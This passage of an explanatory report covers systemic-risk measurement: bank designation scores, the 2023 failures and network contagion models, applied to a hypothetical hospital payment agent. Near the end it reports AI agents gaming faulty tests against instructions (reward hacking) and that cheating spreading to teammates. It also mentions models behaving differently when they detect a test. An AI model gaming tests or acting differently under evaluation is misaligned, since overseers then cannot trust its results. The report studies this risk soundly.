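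Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016), in *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, chose an outcome closer to harm to third parties. They examined how changes in each of 19 measures of systemic risk affected later shocks to industrial production and other economic indicators in the United States and Europe, over several decades. They studied the shape of the distribution of these shocks because a measure of systemic risk should warn of unusually bad outcomes even if it cannot predict the average month. Brownlees and colleagues cite the paper among several that found such measures to have limited predictive power. But Giglio and colleagues also combined the 19 measures into indexes, which did predict economic shocks in data not used to build them.

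Pooling several weak signals therefore seems worthwhile, although a regulator cannot use an index for the whole system to decide which firm to designate.

### The spring of 2023

A ranking also covers only the firms that somebody has thought to rank. Brownlees and colleagues studied members of the New York Clearing House, but the panic of 1907 centred on trust companies, most of which did not belong to it. Worried customers withdrew their money from the trusts and deposited much of it in the Clearing House banks. Brownlees and colleagues point out that a regulator watching deposits at those banks would have thought the system fairly stable.

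Something similar happened with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $209 billion of assets and was far from being a G-SIB. It has never been on the Basel Committee's published lists of the banks it scores or of the other large banks that report data without receiving a score. Its assets were about 0.2 per cent of the sample's total exposures at the end of 2022, which would have given it roughly 20 points for size, against a cut-off of 130 for the overall score.

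That Sunday the American authorities nevertheless invoked the "systemic risk exception", which allowed them to protect all of the bank's deposits, including those above the insured limit of $250,000. They did the same for Signature Bank, which regulators closed that day. First Republic, a third bank with many uninsured deposits, failed on 1 May.

In an April 2023 review, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, concluded that one bank's distress can spread to others even if the bank is not extremely large, has few close ties to other financial firms and provides no critical service. Those conditions correspond closely to three of the Basel Committee's five categories: size, interconnectedness and substitutability.

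The indicators mostly missed risks that came from the depositors. Many were technology companies that shared the same investors and heard the same rumours, and about 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. The bank had also bought long-dated bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Many other banks had done the same, so its failure gave their depositors a reason to worry. The interconnectedness category does not cover two banks that never deal with each other but have similar bonds and nervous customers.

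In the Committee's defence, its score is meant to find banks of global importance, and national regulators handle smaller ones. The United States had loosened its rules for banks like Silicon Valley Bank a few years earlier, largely because of their size. It is also uncertain how far the damage would have spread without the guarantee. The authorities had a weekend to decide and good reason to be cautious.

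The score did better with Credit Suisse, which was on the G-SIB list published in November 2022, though in the lowest bucket. Customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last quarter of that year. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over the bank, with emergency central bank loans and a government guarantee against some losses. They clearly thought a disorderly failure would do great harm, which is what the designation implied.

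But the extra capital that comes with designation did not save Credit Suisse. At the end of 2022 its common equity was about 14 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, well above what regulators required. Capital absorbs losses, but the bank's immediate problem was that customers were withdrawing their money.

### Shrinking for the new year

Most of the G-SIB indicators record a bank's position on a single day, usually 31 December, so a bank can also lower its score by shrinking for a few days around that date.

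The hypothetical bank that scored 283 had €30,000 billion of privately traded derivatives. If it cut them by 4 per cent over the new year, its score would drop by one point, which would not change its surcharge. But a one-point drop would move a bank with 230 points into a lower bucket and reduce its surcharge from 1.5 to 1 per cent. If that bank had €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €4 billion less equity.

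Economists at the European Central Bank led by Markus Behn reported in 2019 that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year. Banks with more to gain and banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust cut back more. These cutbacks may distort the ranking as well as the scores, since some banks are better at making them than others.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year. If a bank had to average its month-end figures, the same cut in derivatives at the end of December would save it only a twelfth of a point. A bank could still shrink all year round, but then it would really be smaller, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage.

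### Too few failures to learn from

Checking the G-SIB score against real harm would require a fair number of failures, among banks with both high and low scores. Since 2012 only one bank on the list, Credit Suisse, has collapsed, and the takeover by UBS contained the damage. The US government guaranteed Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, so we also can't observe what its failure would have done without that guarantee. Governments step in when they expect harm to spread, so we have the least evidence about the most important cases.

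Going further back provides more crises, but the banks in them faced different dangers. Brownlees and colleagues describe how American banks once funded themselves by issuing their own banknotes, and the main risk was the collateral behind the notes. Regulators tightened the rules on collateral and banks moved to uninsured deposits, which led to the runs of 1873 to 1933. Deposit insurance then made most deposits safe, and banks turned to other kinds of short-term borrowing, which led to the crisis of 2008. An indicator that picked out the risky banks in one period was of little use in the next. Brownlees and colleagues hope that share prices will work better across periods, because shareholders always stand to lose money and so have a reason to look for the current danger.

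Designation also changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. If the surcharge works, designated banks will rarely fail, and critics can say the list was too cautious. The payment agent's regulator would have the same problem. Suppose it judged the agent dangerous and required every hospital to keep staff who could pay suppliers by hand. If the agent then went down for a week and every supplier kept delivering, the regulator could not tell from that alone whether its judgement had been wrong or its precaution had worked.

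## When do network models predict a cascade?

Network models trace how one firm's trouble reaches another, which share prices cannot show. A modeller lists the firms, records who owes or supplies whom, adds a rule for when one firm's failure brings down the next, and works through the consequences. The method requires knowing these links but not past prices, so it can in principle cover a product with no history.

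### Firms that owe one another

A bank that is not paid may be unable to pay its own creditors, and the shortfall can travel in a circle back to the first bank. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out how to settle all the debts at once. No firm pays more than it has. A firm that cannot pay in full pays as much as it can and divides the money among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Firm *i* therefore pays

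*p*ᵢ = min(*d*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ),

where *d*ᵢ is its total debt, *c*ᵢ is the value of its outside assets, such as mortgages, *x*ᵢ is what it has just lost on them, and *a*ⱼᵢ is the fraction of firm *j*'s debts that it owes to firm *i*. Every payment depends on the others, but Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. To find it, assume that everyone pays in full, see who cannot, reduce their payments, and repeat until nothing changes.

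*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) gives an example with a large bank and four small ones. The large bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each small bank, so its net worth is 10. Each small bank has outside assets of 50, is owed 10 by the large bank and owes 55 to outsiders, so its net worth is 5. If the large bank loses 10, its net worth falls to zero, but it can still pay its debts in full. If it loses 80, it has 70 left to pay debts of 140, so it pays half of each. The small banks then receive 5 instead of 10 and can only just pay their own creditors. Any larger loss makes all five banks default.

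It takes a big loss to get that far because most of the shortfall falls on creditors outside the network. When the large bank pays half its debts, its outside creditors lose 50 and the four small banks lose a total of 20.

The method fits the hospital payment agent poorly. In Eisenberg and Noe's system, a firm stops paying because it has run out of money, but a hospital whose software has stopped still has the money in its account. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) also notes that the framework excludes debts that fall due at different times, and the harm to the hospital's suppliers comes entirely from late payment.

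### Robust to most shocks and fragile to a few

A simpler kind of model is based on the number of failed neighbours rather than on amounts. *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures* (Watts, 2000; best-known version published in 2002) describes a network in which each node has a tolerance. A node fails permanently once the fraction of its neighbours that have failed exceeds its tolerance. This rule can describe fads and power cuts as well as bankruptcies.

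Whether a single failure can spread depends on how many neighbours each node has. If a node has 10 neighbours, one failure is a tenth of them, so it brings the node down only if the node's tolerance is below 0.1. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reports that in a random network where every node has the same tolerance, a single failure can spread across the network if the tolerance is below 1/*k*, where *k* is the average number of links per node, and stays local if the tolerance is higher.

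More links can therefore stop a cascade, but with too few links it cannot spread. Whitney's *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* puts the lower limit at about one link per node, where the network breaks into separate pieces. That limit is a contagion threshold, a level of connection above which a local failure can spread widely. Near the upper limit, nodes resist failure because most of their many neighbours have not failed.

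A bank can absorb losses up to the value of its capital. Suppose a bank has lent 20 per cent of its assets to other banks in equal amounts, has capital worth 4 per cent of its assets, and recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. If it has four borrowers, one default costs it 5 per cent of its assets and it fails. If it has eight, one default costs it 2.5 per cent and it survives, but two would make it fail. A cascade seldom starts in a system of such well-connected banks, but if one does, many banks will have lent to two or more of the failed banks and will fail too.

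*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) describes financial systems as "robust-yet-fragile" because contagion may be unlikely but extremely widespread when it happens. The paper adds that the system's survival of fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have been taken as a reliable guide to its later robustness. This makes it hard to judge an application by its deployment history, since a robust-yet-fragile network would usually produce a long run of contained failures.

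### The hospitals when the payment agent stops

In the hospital example, a supplier stops delivering when three or more of its 10 customers stop paying. One hospital's failure can't stop any supplier, so it doesn't spread. The danger is that the agent fails for all its users at once.

The calculation needs some assumptions. The agent stays down long enough for suppliers to react, no hospital goes back to paying by hand, and all the other hospitals keep paying. The hospitals that use the agent are scattered at random among the suppliers' customers. Then at 20 per cent adoption each of a supplier's 10 customers has a 0.2 chance of being a user, and the number of users among them follows the binomial distribution:

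- no users: 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107
- exactly one: 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 0.268
- exactly two: 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ = 0.302

These add up to 0.678, which leaves a 0.322 chance of three or more. With 5,000 suppliers, about 1,611 stop delivering. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Adoption | Chance that a supplier stops | Suppliers that stop | Suppliers lost by an average non-user hospital (of 50) |
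|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 351 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 32% | 1,611 | 13.1 |
| 40% | 83% | 4,164 | 38.4 |

The last column shows the spillover onto hospitals that never bought the agent. Their suppliers are slightly less likely to stop than the average supplier, because at least one customer, the hospital itself, is still paying. Doubling adoption from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies the number of stopped suppliers by 4.6, so an estimate proportional to the number of users would be far too low.

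The table covers only the first round of damage. A second round depends on how hospitals respond to losing suppliers. Suppose for now that a hospital that loses at least 20 of its 50 suppliers has to cancel so much treatment that it stops paying the rest. At 10 per cent adoption, almost no non-user hospital loses that many, and the damage ends with the 351 suppliers. At 20 per cent, about 18 of the 800 non-users lose that many. Each of the 18 buys from about a dozen suppliers that were already missing two payers, and losing one more makes those suppliers stop too. About 60 more hospitals then reach the 20-supplier limit, and the failures continue until every hospital and supplier has stopped.

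At 18 per cent adoption, only one or two non-user hospitals would reach the limit, and the spread would die out with about 1,300 suppliers stopped. With these numbers, the contagion threshold therefore lies between 180 and 200 users. It would be hard to detect from the first round, because 1,300 stopped suppliers do not look very different from 1,600. A small trial would have far fewer users than the threshold.

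A real system is unlikely to collapse so completely, because staff would start making payments by hand and the government would step in. The modeller would also have to assume how quickly they would do so.

### When dense links help and when they hurt

Economists long disagreed about whether dense connections make a financial system safer. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that the answer depends on the size of the shock. The paper compares networks in which every bank owes, and is owed, the same total, including a "complete" network, where each bank borrows equally from all the others, and a "ring", where each borrows from only one. Every bank must also pay senior creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks.

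In an ordinary year each bank earns *a* and pays *v* to its senior creditors, which leaves a surplus of *a* − *v*. With *n* banks, the system's total surplus is

ε* = *n*(*a* − *v*).

In an example with 10 banks, each has a surplus of 1, so ε* is 10, and the debts between them are large. One bank loses 5.5. Its surplus covers 1, so it falls 4.5 short on its debts to other banks. In the complete network, the other nine banks split that shortfall and lose 0.5 each, which their surpluses cover. In the ring, a single bank takes the whole 4.5, absorbs 1 and passes on 3.5. Each bank after it also absorbs up to 1 and passes on the rest, until five banks have defaulted, including the first.

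If the loss is 12 instead, the shortfall in the complete network is 11, or about 1.2 for each of the other nine banks, and all of them default. Every bank in the ring defaults too. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when a loss exceeds the critical size, the complete network and the ring are the least stable networks, and a network of weakly linked groups is more stable. If the 10 banks were split into two unconnected groups of five, the loss of 12 would make every bank in one group default but wouldn't affect the other group.

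Dividing the system protects the other banks but increases the losses of the ruined group's depositors, who are its senior creditors. The group can absorb only 5 of the 12, so they lose 7, whereas they would lose 2 in the complete network.

Something similar happens with the hospitals if the agent's users are concentrated rather than scattered, as the table assumed. They might all buy from the same suppliers, who have no other customers, if the vendor sold to only one region. At 10 per cent adoption, a failure of the agent would then stop 500 suppliers, compared with 351 in the scattered case. At 20 per cent, it would stop 1,000, compared with 1,611. Scattering spreads a small shock thinly enough for most suppliers to bear, but it spreads a large one almost everywhere. Hospitals that do not use the agent are better off with concentration at any level of adoption, because none of their suppliers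 stop. A list of the vendor's planned customers is therefore more informative than their number, provided somebody knows which suppliers they use.

### Distress short of default

In all these models a firm that has lost most of its capital but can still pay does no harm to anyone. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, dropped that assumption. They give each bank a level of distress, *h*, between 0 (healthy) and 1 (in default). When bank *i* becomes distressed, the distress of a bank *j* that has invested in it rises by

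*W*ᵢⱼ × *h*ᵢ, where *W*ᵢⱼ = min(1, *j*'s exposure to *i* ÷ *j*'s capital).

Suppose bank B's loan to bank A equals half of B's capital, and bank C's loan to B equals 40 per cent of C's capital. If A defaults and repays nothing, B's distress is 0.5 and C's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Under a rule that counts only defaults, C would be unaffected because B has not defaulted. Each bank passes on its distress only once, so the same loss isn't counted repeatedly around a loop of loans. A bank's DebtRank is the total distress it causes in the other banks, weighted by their share of the system's economic value.

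Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 institutions that borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve between 2007 and 2010. The institutions' average DebtRank was 0.08 at the start of the crisis and 0.52 at its peak. When all 22 began with a distress of 0.1, the total loss was between 22 and 65 per cent, depending on the date. The correlation between a bank's assets and its DebtRank never reached 0.4, so size was a poor guide to DebtRank.

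Nobody outside the banks knew how much they had lent each other, so Battiston and colleagues used the banks' shareholdings in one another as a substitute and took the scale of the exposures from Brazilian data. They kept the links fixed as of the end of 2007 and raised the banks' impacts on one another as their market values fell. The sharp rise in DebtRank therefore reflects falling share prices rather than any change in who was exposed to whom. Battiston and colleagues advise caution about the results.

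The idea of partial distress still seems sound, and it applies to suppliers as much as to banks. At 20 per cent adoption, 57 per cent of suppliers would have one or two customers who had stopped paying. The threshold calculation counts these suppliers as unharmed, but some would surely cut their orders, delay wages or ask for cash in advance.

### Simulations with real banks

Central banks have tried such models on their own countries' banks. *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (Upper, 2011) reviewed more than 15 of these studies. In most of them, the researcher assumes one bank fails and its lenders lose a fixed fraction of what it owes them. Any lender whose loss exceeds its capital fails too, and the researcher repeats the step until no more banks fail.

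In the worst simulated cases, contagion destroyed banks with 20 per cent of the system's assets in Belgium and 16 per cent in both Italy and the United Kingdom. Studies of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little danger. One German simulation reached 76 per cent, but the figure fell to 15 per cent once it included the guarantees that German banks had. A Dutch study produced a similarly alarming result when it treated all the other banks of Europe as a single bank and let it fail, but no failure of a Dutch bank brought down more than 7 per cent.

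Whether a model predicts a cascade depends heavily on the fraction that lenders lose when a borrower fails, which is very hard to know in advance. When the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974, its creditors expected heavy losses, but by 1999 they had recovered 72 per cent of their claims.

Letting one bank fail for no stated reason is also an unrealistic way to start a simulated crisis. Upper points out that the vast majority of banking crises began with a shock that hit several banks together. Helmut Elsinger, Alfred Lehar and Martin Summer built such shocks into a model of the Austrian banks. They drew thousands of random combinations of market and credit losses, applied each one to every bank at once, and used Eisenberg and Noe's method to work out which banks could still pay their debts. A companion study used British data. Upper reports that failures by contagion were rare compared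 with failures caused directly by losses on loans to households and companies. But contagion was much more likely when a common shock had already weakened the banks, and it could then affect a large part of the system.

There is hardly any direct evidence to check these findings against. Upper knew of no bank that had ever failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though Herstatt's collapse came close to causing such a failure. The danger may be small, or governments may always have stepped in first. In one study he cites, almost three-quarters of 104 bank failures involved a bailout.

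Upper judges that the simulations are better at identifying dangerous banks than at predicting the damage. In his work on German data, certain banks repeatedly appeared as potential triggers however he specified the model. SRISK also ranked banks better than it predicted amounts, but Upper's evidence is agreement between models, not a comparison with real failures.

### Filling in links that nobody can see

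Most of these researchers did not have a full list of who had lent to whom. A bank's balance sheet gives only the total it has lent to other banks and the total it has borrowed from them. For 50 banks, researchers would have to estimate 2,450 possible loans from 100 totals. They usually assume that each bank spreads its lending over the others as evenly as the totals allow, a method called maximum entropy.

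Real banks deal with a limited set of partners, so the estimated network has far too many links. Researchers in three countries compared it with reported exposures. In Italy, it understated contagion when lenders lost a small fraction of their money and overstated it when they lost a large one. In Belgium, it gave more severe contagion than the reported exposures did at high loss rates. In the Netherlands, it understated contagion. The Italian pattern fits Acemoglu and colleagues' result that evenly spread lending absorbs small shocks and transmits large ones.

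In the hospital example, the error can be large. A regulator might know what each hospital spends and what each supplier earns, but not who buys from whom. It might then assume that every hospital spreads its spending across all 5,000 suppliers. Under that assumption, at 20 per cent adoption, a failure of the agent would cost every supplier 20 per cent of its income. If a supplier stops when it loses 30 per cent (three customers out of 10), the regulator would estimate that none would stop, when the true figure is 1,611. At 40 per cent adoption, it would estimate that all 5,000 would stop, when the true figure is 4,164.

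Payment records are a better source where they exist. Danish researchers reconstructed overnight loans by searching for a payment from one bank to another and a slightly larger payment back the next day. The results completely matched the banks' own reports on the days they could check. The same method worked less well in the United States, where some banks pay the interest separately. A regulator of the payment agent might not need to infer links this way, since hospitals' purchase ledgers already list their suppliers. But somebody would have to collect the ledgers, including those of hospitals that don't intend to buy the agent.

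### Limits that need no map

Glasserman and Young took another way round the missing data. They asked how bad contagion could be whatever the pattern of links. Their answer for a single bank uses three figures: its net worth *w*, its outside assets divided by its net worth (λ), and the fraction of its debts that it owes to other financial firms (β). They multiply these into a contagion index,

*w* × β × (λ − 1).

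A bank can lose at most all of its outside assets. Its net worth absorbs the first part of the loss, which leaves *w*(λ − 1) for its creditors, and a fraction β of that falls on other financial firms. If a group of other banks has a combined net worth greater than the index, the first bank's failure can't bring down the whole group.

In the example with five banks, the large bank has a net worth of 10, a λ of 15 and a β of 2/7 (it owes 40 of its 140 to the small banks), which gives it an index of 40. The small banks have a combined net worth of 20, so the formula can't rule out that they all fail, and a loss above 80 at the large bank does make them all fail. If their combined net worth were more than 40, no loss at the large bank could make them all fail.

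For the 50 largest banks in the 2011 European stress tests, β(λ − 1) averaged 3.2, so a typical bank could not topple a group whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own. Glasserman and Young also put a limit on how much the links between banks add to expected losses across the whole system. If no bank has more than a 1 per cent chance of losing its entire net worth through direct losses, the links between these banks add at most 1.75 per cent. The limit rises to 4.2 per cent if each default wastes a further 50 cents for every euro of the shortfall.

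These numbers are very small, and *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks* also found that system-wide contagion was largely negligible in the vast majority of the networks it generated. These results support a serious objection to using network models, which is that a regulator might as well assess each firm separately if chains of default add so little.

There are two reasons to doubt that the limit is so low. First, it applies to the average loss, which can be small even when a rare loss would be catastrophic, especially in a system that is robust yet fragile. The result on expected losses also excludes shocks with very heavy tails, in which extreme losses are comparatively common. Second, Glasserman and Young give a bank's outside creditors and its fellow banks equal priority for repayment, so outsiders absorb much of any shortfall. Acemoglu and colleagues put the outsiders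 first, and they argue that equal priority in effect caps the size of the shock that can reach other banks. Glasserman and Young reply that both kinds of lender hold the same kinds of bank debt, which makes it hard to rank them. German supervisors told Upper that practice was mixed, with some interbank claims ranking below deposits and others not. The dispute therefore depends on contract terms, which vary from country to country.

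### Default contagion and shared exposure

Glasserman and Young think networks can do harm, but mostly in ways other than chains of default. A bank in trouble may sell its assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets everywhere (a fire sale). Lenders who are unsure which bank will fail next may stop lending to all of them. Investors may mark down a bank's debt because it might default, and everyone who holds the debt then takes a loss, even if the bank never defaults. The Basel Committee estimated that about two-thirds of the losses from counterparty risk in the financial crisis came from such markdowns and the rest from actual defaults.

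The best-known case is the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. According to Upper, no major institution failed because of its direct exposure to Lehman, although massive government support may explain that. But uncertainty about who had lost money brought lending to a halt, and losses on Lehman's debt set off a run on large money market funds, which none of the simulations included. Upper thinks even a state-of-the-art model would probably have missed the wider effects of the failure, because the banks in the models don't react as trouble approaches.

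In a simulation that Upper describes, Jeannette Müller supposed that all Swiss banks called in their loans to one another at the same time. Banks holding almost 90 per cent of the system's assets ran out of cash, while banks holding just under 5 per cent became insolvent. A model of insolvency alone would have shown only a minor problem.

Modelers can add fire sales and panic, but each addition needs another rule for how people behave. Upper doubts that anyone could tell in advance which of these mechanisms will matter in the next crisis. The objection is therefore some reason to doubt forecasts of how many euros will be lost or how many wards will close, but a much weaker reason to ignore the links, since Elsinger and his colleagues found that common shocks and contagion make each other worse.

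The payment agent's users also share an exposure to the agent itself. Suppose 20 per cent of hospitals use the agent, and each hospital's agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given week. If the failures are independent, the probability that a given customer of a supplier stops paying that week is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The chance that three or more of the supplier's 10 customers stop in the same week is about 120 × 0.002³, or one in a million, where 120 is the number of ways to choose three customers from 10. Across 5,000 suppliers, the expected number that stop delivering is about 0.005 a week.

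If the agent instead has the same 1 per cent chance of failing at every hospital at once, and otherwise fails at none, the expected number is 0.01 × 1,611, or about 16. In both cases an average of two hospitals a week have a failed agent, so the agent's failure rate would look the same. The expected harm to suppliers is more than 3,000 times greater when the hospitals' agents fail together. Most real systems lie between these two cases, because some faults are confined to one hospital and others are in the model or software that all the hospitals share.

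Observing the system in use would be a slow way to learn which kind it was. If the weekly chance of a common failure is 1 per cent, there is a 59 per cent chance that a whole year passes without one. The vendor can say much sooner which parts of the agent all its customers share.

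## Can network models be fitted to an unreleased AI application?

Models of bank contagion use balance sheets, loan records and payment data, none of which exists for an application that nobody has used. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the same kind of mathematics to groups of AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave open the problem of how to estimate real values. For a regulator, the paper is mainly useful as a guide to what to measure.

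### Expected harm from one agent

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the fraction lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent, this becomes

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × extent of exposure.

If each step an agent takes has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in the *T* steps between human checks is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ. Severity is the size of the harm times the fraction that nobody undoes. Exposure, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius, is how much the action can reach.

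Suppose the hospital payment agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each payment, of corrupting its list of bank details, and staff check the list after every 100 payments. The chance of a harmful action between checks is just under 1 per cent. A corrupted list misdirects 50 payments of €10,000 each. Staff notice in time in 80 per cent of cases and recover the money in half of those, so 60 per cent stays lost, or €6,000 per payment. The expected harm is about 0.01 × €6,000 × 50 = €3,000 for every 100 payments. Checking half as often would almost double it. (Nagaraj and Lee write that the chance of harm rises more than proportionally, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

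Multiplying averages in this way underestimates the expected loss if one event worsens all three factors. An attacker who tricks the agent into a bad payment may also silence the alerts and gain access to more accounts. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, attacks occurred in 3 per cent of sessions but accounted for 98 per cent of the worst sessions, and the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages.

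Spillover potential leaves out the formula's first factor, the chance of failure. The other two factors are closer to spillover potential, but whoever deploys the agent can choose which harms to count. A hospital that counted only its own lost money would leave out the loss to an unpaid supplier.

### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

When agents fail independently, the average harm across a large group is fairly predictable because high and low harms balance out. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this no longer holds when the agents share a model. They split each agent's harm into an independent part and a part caused by a common shock, such as a bad model update, that hits every agent at once. They then calculate the expected shortfall, which is the average harm per agent in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

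In their example, the independent harm averages 0.15 per agent. The common shock happens 3 per cent of the time and adds 1 to every agent's harm, so the overall average is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The worst 5 per cent of cases include all the shocks, which make up three-fifths of them. In a very large group, the expected shortfall is therefore

0.15 + 0.03 ÷ 0.05 = 0.75.

Adding more agents does not lower it. Without the common shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the group grew. These amounts are also per agent, so the total harm from a shock rises with every new customer.

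The proof assumes that the chance of a common shock is known, but this is probably the hardest input to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an organisation may have had one such event in its history, or none. Testing helps very little. If a vendor tested the payment agent for 26 weeks without a common failure, the weekly chance of one could still be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

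### When trouble passes between agents

Agents can also affect one another directly, for example by sharing passwords or reading one another's work. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent is linked to *c* others on average, and that trouble crosses each link with probability *q*. They multiply the two:

β = *c* × *q*.

The contagion threshold is at β = 1. Above it, an outbreak can reach a fraction *S* of all the agents, where

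*S* = 1 − e^(−β*S*).

A large outbreak reaches 31 per cent of the agents if β is 1.2 and 80 per cent if β is 2. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups would reduce the 80 per cent to 20, provided the outbreak starts in only one group.

Harm can also spread through messages between agents, because a compromised agent may persuade others to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee calculate a second product for this route and add it to the first. If the technical links give 0.8 and persuasion gives 0.4, the total is 1.2, and the outbreak can reach 31 per cent of agents even though the technical links alone are below the threshold of 1. But the addition is valid only if a persuaded agent can then spread harm by both routes. If it can only persuade others, a large outbreak requires one of the two products to exceed 1 by itself. Neither does here, so the outbreak stays small.

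The formula also assumes that any two agents are equally likely to be linked, whereas real networks often have hubs. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have a threshold too, but not at exactly the same point.

If agents copy each other more under stress, their harms rise together even when each one runs on a different model. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models followed the crowd less often than finance professionals had, though instructions to maximise profit made them follow it more. Nobody has yet tested whether agents copy more under stress.

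Contagion between agents may matter little for the hospitals. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of AI assistants that sort patients by urgency, the assistants do not compromise one another directly, so the main danger is a failure they all share. Payment agents at separate hospitals are much the same, unless the vendor gives them a shared memory or suppliers start using agents that negotiate with them.

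### Which inputs the vendor can measure

The vendor of the payment agent could obtain some of these inputs before launch:

| Input | What the vendor can do before release | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and payment limits | List them | Whether hospitals will widen them |
| Planned integrations | List them | What customers will connect later |
| Shared model, software and tools | List them | What the vendor's own suppliers share |
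| Chance of a harmful action | Estimate it from tests | How attackers will adapt, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Fraction of harm that staff can undo | Estimate it from drills | Whether an attack would also disable the alerts |
| Correlation of errors | Measure it | Whether the test cases resemble real work |
| Transmission between agents | Measure it in part | Whether the rate holds outside the experiment |
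| Chance of a common shock | Very little | Almost everything |
| Future users and the firms that depend on them | Make a forecast | The network itself, which does not exist yet |

The last row is a problem for payment agents in general. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes adoption as still at an early stage. Borrowing a network from another field is also risky. Darius and colleagues argue that the interactions in a financial system's collapse have a structure that probably occurs in no other field.

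### Correlated errors

Correlated errors are fairly easy to measure before deployment, because a tester can put the same questions to several models. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one dataset and found that they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. In that dataset, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same underlying architecture about 8 points more often.

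The study also simulated an effect on third parties. Twenty firms used language models to rank applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably a poor match for the job, so errors don't explain the whole difference.

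Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, but even very different forecasters will miss the same surprises. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two datasets from Kim and colleagues' study. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because they learned the same mistake will look hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data cannot settle which explanation is right.

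This dispute matters less for estimating spillover than for choosing a remedy. If every hospital's agent misreads the same kind of invoice, suppliers go unpaid whether the invoice was hard to read or the models had learned the same mistake. A regulator would need to know the cause, because requiring hospitals to use different models would do little about invoices that are hard for any model to read.

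Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much such a remedy might achieve. If two models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

In tests of 15 models on true and false statements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, if both models are wrong 10 per cent of the time, this would reduce joint errors from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent, while halving both error rates with the correlation still at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0 per cent. The measured benefit of mixing families was also small. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one way of reading the models' judgements, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

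Studies of other tasks also find that extra models or agents add less than their number suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten forecasting agents running on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five programs written by different models voted on the answer, and voting improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

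None of these tasks involves paying invoices. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* recommends checking any measure of similarity against a relevant failure. For the payment agent, that would mean giving the candidate models the same forged, duplicated and badly scanned invoices and counting how often they make the same wrong payment.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

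Experiments can also measure transmission. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with design and analysis fixed in advance, on about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and failed correct programs. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone tailored their code anyway 7 per cent of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

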